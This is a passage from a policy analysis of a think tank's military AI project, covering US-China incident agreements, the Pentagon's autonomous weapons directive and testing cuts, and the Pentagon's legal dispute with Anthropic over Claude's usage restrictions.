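Deliberate cheating depends on what a state expects to gain. Suppose the state that fires first sinks the other vessel with probability *p*, and otherwise loses its own vessel to return fire. Both vessels are worth *V*, and *C* is the state's loss from having started the fight, including blame, retaliation and the risk of war. Firing first then gains the state *pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* − *C* on average, or (2*p* − 1)*V* − *C*, compared with zero for holding fire. At *p* = 0.5, it gains nothing even if *C* is zero. At *p* = 0.9, it gains 0.8*V* − *C*, so it is better off firing unless *C* exceeds four-fifths of a vessel's value.

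The rule should hold in peacetime, when *C* is enormous because a war would be far worse than losing a drone boat. It weakens once a government thinks war is coming anyway, since *C* then shrinks toward zero. It weakens further if that government expects its rival to fire first, because it will probably lose the vessel if it waits. The agreement is therefore much better at preventing a war that nobody wants than at restraining a state that has decided to fight.

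Technology can also make a rule too dangerous to follow. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. The older law of capture at sea set rules for stopping merchant ships and protecting their crews, but a submarine that surfaced to comply exposed itself to attack. Attempts to regulate submarines failed, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule against firing first could be similarly hard to follow for small armed drones that survive only by surprise.

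### The record of earlier agreements

The model for the proposal is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after talks that began in 1967. It restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, gave the two navies ways to signal their movements, and required regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre cite its perceived success in reducing the risk of escalation.

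The record with China is worse. The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for encounters in the air and at sea in 2014, yet incidents between their forces continued. There might have been more incidents without these agreements, so they weren't necessarily useless. Similarly, the 1972 agreement may deserve less credit than it gets, because we can't know what would have happened during the Cold War without it.

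The border agreements between China and India are better evidence that such agreements can partly work. They did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers on both sides mostly avoided firearms, as the agreements required, which probably limited the deaths. This rule, too, concerned something visible, since soldiers can see whether their opponents are carrying rifles.

The Soviet example may not apply to China. American and Soviet leaders set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. China never went through a comparable scare, as CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out, and this helps explain its skepticism about arms control. China also objects to many US patrols near its coast, so it may not want to make them safer. In a 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, recommended confidence-building measures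 with the United States that would include military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example. This is a hopeful sign, but one officer's article is weak evidence of what his government wants.

### What CNAS's authors think China will agree to

CNAS's researchers agree that talks are worth holding but disagree about what they can achieve. In July 2023 Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Greene, described five ways military AI could undermine stability between the United States and China. Stokes has since been among the more hopeful about talks. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), he and Daniel Remler called military AI "the most tractable issue" in possible AI talks with Beijing. They reasoned that both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas the two compete over markets and distrust each other on misuse, partly because Beijing uses AI to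 track dissidents.

Stokes and Remler wanted experts from both sides to work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, and then to discuss conventional weapons. They also asked what should happen when one country's drone ship collides with another's. They acknowledged China's poor record of keeping agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argued that because the United States already has a policy on military AI, its diplomats can press for responsible behavior without accepting new limits on US forces. This approach protects the United States from a bad bargain but gives China little reason to change what it does.

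An April 2024 article in The Diplomat, which CNAS reposted, recommended nearly the opposite order. It proposed starting with shared standards for testing civilian AI and leaving security out so that the conversation would be more candid. The first approach assumes that fear of war will persuade Beijing to negotiate, while the article's approach assumes that military secrecy will keep Beijing from saying anything useful in security talks.

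Bill Drexel was more pessimistic in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He rated the potential for cooperation with China as low on the norms of armed conflict and medium-low on catastrophic risks, and urged Washington to seek "decisive technical superiority". He thought near-equality would be dangerous because an uncooperative China would then drag both countries into a race to the bottom. Despite his doubts about the results, he wanted the United States to expand its diplomacy on military AI and on AI in nuclear command and control.

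Drexel fears the same race as Horowitz and Scharre but would respond differently. If suspicion drives the race, the all-out American effort to pull ahead that he favors could speed it up. Drexel replies that the competition is already under way and that there is no better feasible alternative. But he and Hannah Kelley had earlier argued that countries take the greatest risks when they think they are only slightly behind. By that reasoning, his strategy would make China more careful only if the American lead became large enough for Beijing to stop trying to close it. Until then, it could make China less careful.

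The title of a 2026 CNAS commentary, *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*, states another position. The commentary, which CNAS lists among the AI Policy Lab's research, predicted that a coming summit between Trump and Xi would disappoint the leaders of top AI labs, who had called for the two countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity for such "pacing", according to the think tank IFP.

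Slowing AI development is much harder to check than behavior at sea. A satellite may be able to see a data center, but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors who could tell might also learn secrets that matter to the rivalry. An article in War on the Rocks traces this dilemma to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's research on why arms control is so rare. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that cheating would be easy as well as hard to detect, and recommends talking without signing anything. Janet Egan of CNAS has discussed technology that might help with verification in *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. American and Chinese researchers are also working on the problem together, as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

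The demand for verification therefore conflicts less with Horowitz and Scharre's position than it seems to. A country that slows its own AI development because its rival promised to do the same could lose badly if the rival cheated, but it risks much less by keeping humans in charge of its nuclear weapons or telling its drone boats not to shoot first in peacetime. Lonergan accordingly judges the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no means of enforcement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose even more modest talks, in which the two countries would exchange technical practices without negotiating a deal.

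## What the US government has adopted, and how much credit the project can claim

Several ideas that CNAS has promoted are now US policy in some form, but that alone does not show that CNAS influenced the policy. Three kinds of evidence can connect a think tank to a policy. An official document or a lawmaker may cite the think tank's work, which shows that someone in government knew of it, although officials also cite research to support decisions they have already made. One of the think tank's authors may help make the policy and can then bring ideas directly into the text. Often, though, the policy only resembles a recommendation, which is weak evidence because a good idea usually has many advocates and officials may have thought of it themselves.

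The project started in August 2022, so it deserves no credit for anything the government did before then, even if its authors do.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Scharre has the best claim to have shaped US policy, but he did that work before he joined CNAS. He led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) dates to 2012. TIME reports that he left the Defense Department in 2013.

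The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. A person need not approve every shot. A commander might satisfy the rule by judging the target, place and time in advance, then sending a drone to destroy radars in a chosen area for one hour.

The Department of Defense reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the phrase about human judgment and the requirement for rigorous, realistic testing. It also clarifies which weapons need an extra review by senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. A defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the old ambiguities in place.

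Michael Horowitz, the University of Pennsylvania professor who wrote the 2021 report on international stability with Scharre, was working at the Pentagon when it revised the directive. He joined in April 2022, according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), and became the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. In July 2023 he became the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, DefenseScoop reports, and he left in August 2024. MeriTalk credits him with "a key part" in overhauling the directive. He must have done that work in his first post, since the revision came out six months before he took the second.

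So two CNAS authors helped make this policy, about a decade apart. That is strong evidence that the two men influenced it, but weak evidence that the project did, because the project did not exist when Scharre wrote the original or when Horowitz took office. The revision also changed too little for anyone to claim much credit for it.

CNAS has a better claim to credit than the project, because it published Horowitz's ideas on military AI shortly before he went into government. A think tank can influence policy this way even if no official reads its reports. In *Catching Up with PWH Faculty Director Michael C. Horowitz* (2024), Horowitz discussed how his earlier work had informed what he did at the Pentagon, but the interview was about his work at the university.

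### Declarations and summits

The State Department announced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. It is not legally binding, but countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI rigorously and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration closely resembles the public commitments to testing that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021, and Horowitz was at the Pentagon when the United States announced it. His position there makes the evidence of influence somewhat stronger than the resemblance alone would, but it again points to Horowitz's influence rather than the project's.

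The first version of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped that line from the final text in November 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a failure. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, instead credits the talks with a later agreement, probably the nuclear one.

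Horowitz and Scharre had recommended such a promise, but so had the National Security Commission on AI, and the United States had made human control its own policy in 2022. Biden would probably have sought the same statement without CNAS.

Trump and Xi have since made further agreements. In May 2026 they met in Beijing and agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. In September they met in Washington and agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the summit, US officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The channel might cover a collision between two drone ships, or the two governments might use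 it only for cyberattacks.

The agreement closest to the project's concerns came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

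The second promise is much weaker. It would let a general approve an offensive and leave drones to choose every target in it. It also would not cover two autonomous vessels that meet in disputed waters, because neither navy would have launched a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and drug controls. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

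The Trump administration is more willing to talk to China than to accept international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump rejected global AI regulation around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States endorsed a set of principles at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

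Much of the 2026 diplomacy with China resembles CNAS proposals. The incident channel is like the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre suggested, and the regular dialogue is like the working group on AI safety that the 2024 article in The Diplomat discussed. Stokes and Remler had wanted Trump to raise military AI with Xi. But there is no sign that anyone from the project took part in the diplomacy, and hotlines between rivals are much older than CNAS. On this evidence, the project can claim only that it supported the policy before the government adopted it.

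### Testimony, citations and the AI Action Plan

Citations would be firmer evidence, but they are scarce. No US law or directive on military AI appears to name the project's reports, though such documents seldom name any think tank. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for lawmakers, has cited Scharre's earlier CNAS work on autonomous weapons. In February 2024, Stokes testified about China's military AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Officials who invite a researcher to testify value that person's expertise, but they may ignore the advice.

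CNAS was also among the thousands of organizations and individuals that sent the White House recommendations for the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan called for a virtual proving ground where the Department of Defense could test AI and autonomous systems. This resembles the common simulation tools that Wallin had recommended that March, but the Pentagon had been testing AI pilots in simulation for years and had little need for CNAS to suggest the idea.

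### Less testing, more speed

The project's most detailed advice is about testing, and the Pentagon has mostly acted against it. On 27 May 2025, two months after CNAS published *Safe and Effective*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' weapons tests. The cuts would leave 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader to oversee the 173 weapons programs on the office's list that year, or nearly four programs per post.

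In his memo, Hegseth told the office to stop doing work that was redundant or not required by law. He expected this to save about $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. Since the services run their own tests, a central office can look like a second layer of bureaucracy. The argument for keeping it is that a service that badly wants a weapon may not be the best judge of whether it works.

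In June 2026, GAO reported that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to do its job. The staff who assess individual weapons said they now had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. They also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. For about two months, the office had trouble getting test data because work on a support contract had stopped.

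Much of this evidence comes from people whose office lost staff, and it describes a greater risk of failure rather than a weapon that has failed. But these people know the work best, and a smaller testing staff will find fewer faults. The cuts apply to all kinds of weapons, but they probably matter most for AI because it is so hard to test.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further in the same direction. Under it, the Pentagon treats military AI as a race that the fastest adopter will win, and therefore accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. The strategy also calls for giving the department's personnel the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

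The Pentagon has reason to deploy new models quickly. AI improves so fast that last year's model may be far worse than an enemy's current one, and troops who use a new model will find faults that testers missed. But 30 days is very little time for the realistic tests that *Off Target* recommended two months after the strategy came out, and a misaligned model might seem to work well in its first weeks of use.

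The project may still have some influence despite these decisions, because the cuts might have been deeper without its work. But it could not protect the kind of testing it considers essential. The Trump administration has been most receptive to CNAS recommendations that require little of it, such as talking to China, and least receptive to those that would slow weapons purchases.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

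In January 2026 Hegseth also directed the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and the department then ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

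The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could endanger troops if a model shut down during an operation. There is also a democratic argument for its position, which is that elected officials and the law, rather than a company, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A promise to stay within the law would not settle the disagreement over weapons, because Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

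In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (4 March 2026), Scharre did not say which side should give way. He agreed with the Pentagon that it must adopt AI faster, and praised its strategy for focusing on speed. But he called it a fallacy to think that policies or ethical worries were holding adoption back, and blamed slow bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. He wrote that the processes for making sure that AI works "will need to catch up."

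Scharre wants rules because a weapon that commanders do not trust is of no use to them, however quickly they got it. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the military effectively took the system out of service for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre also compared two cyberweapons that spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian weapon without such safeguards, caused $10 billion in damage.

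These examples support Scharre's case for testing better than his claim about what slows adoption. The article offers no evidence for that claim, though the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons gives it some support, because the directive calls for tests and reviews but prohibits no weapon outright. Scharre does not settle whether a company may limit what the military does with its product, which is the question at the center of the dispute.

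He is right that the military would need better testing whoever won. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help prioritize targets and plan strikes, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare might not cover a system that only advises a human officer, but an officer who trusts the system too much could still approve an attack on the wrong building.

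The courts have so far given each side a victory. Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and in August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

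On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt Claude's reliability in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

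Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's reason was that the full court had overturned rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
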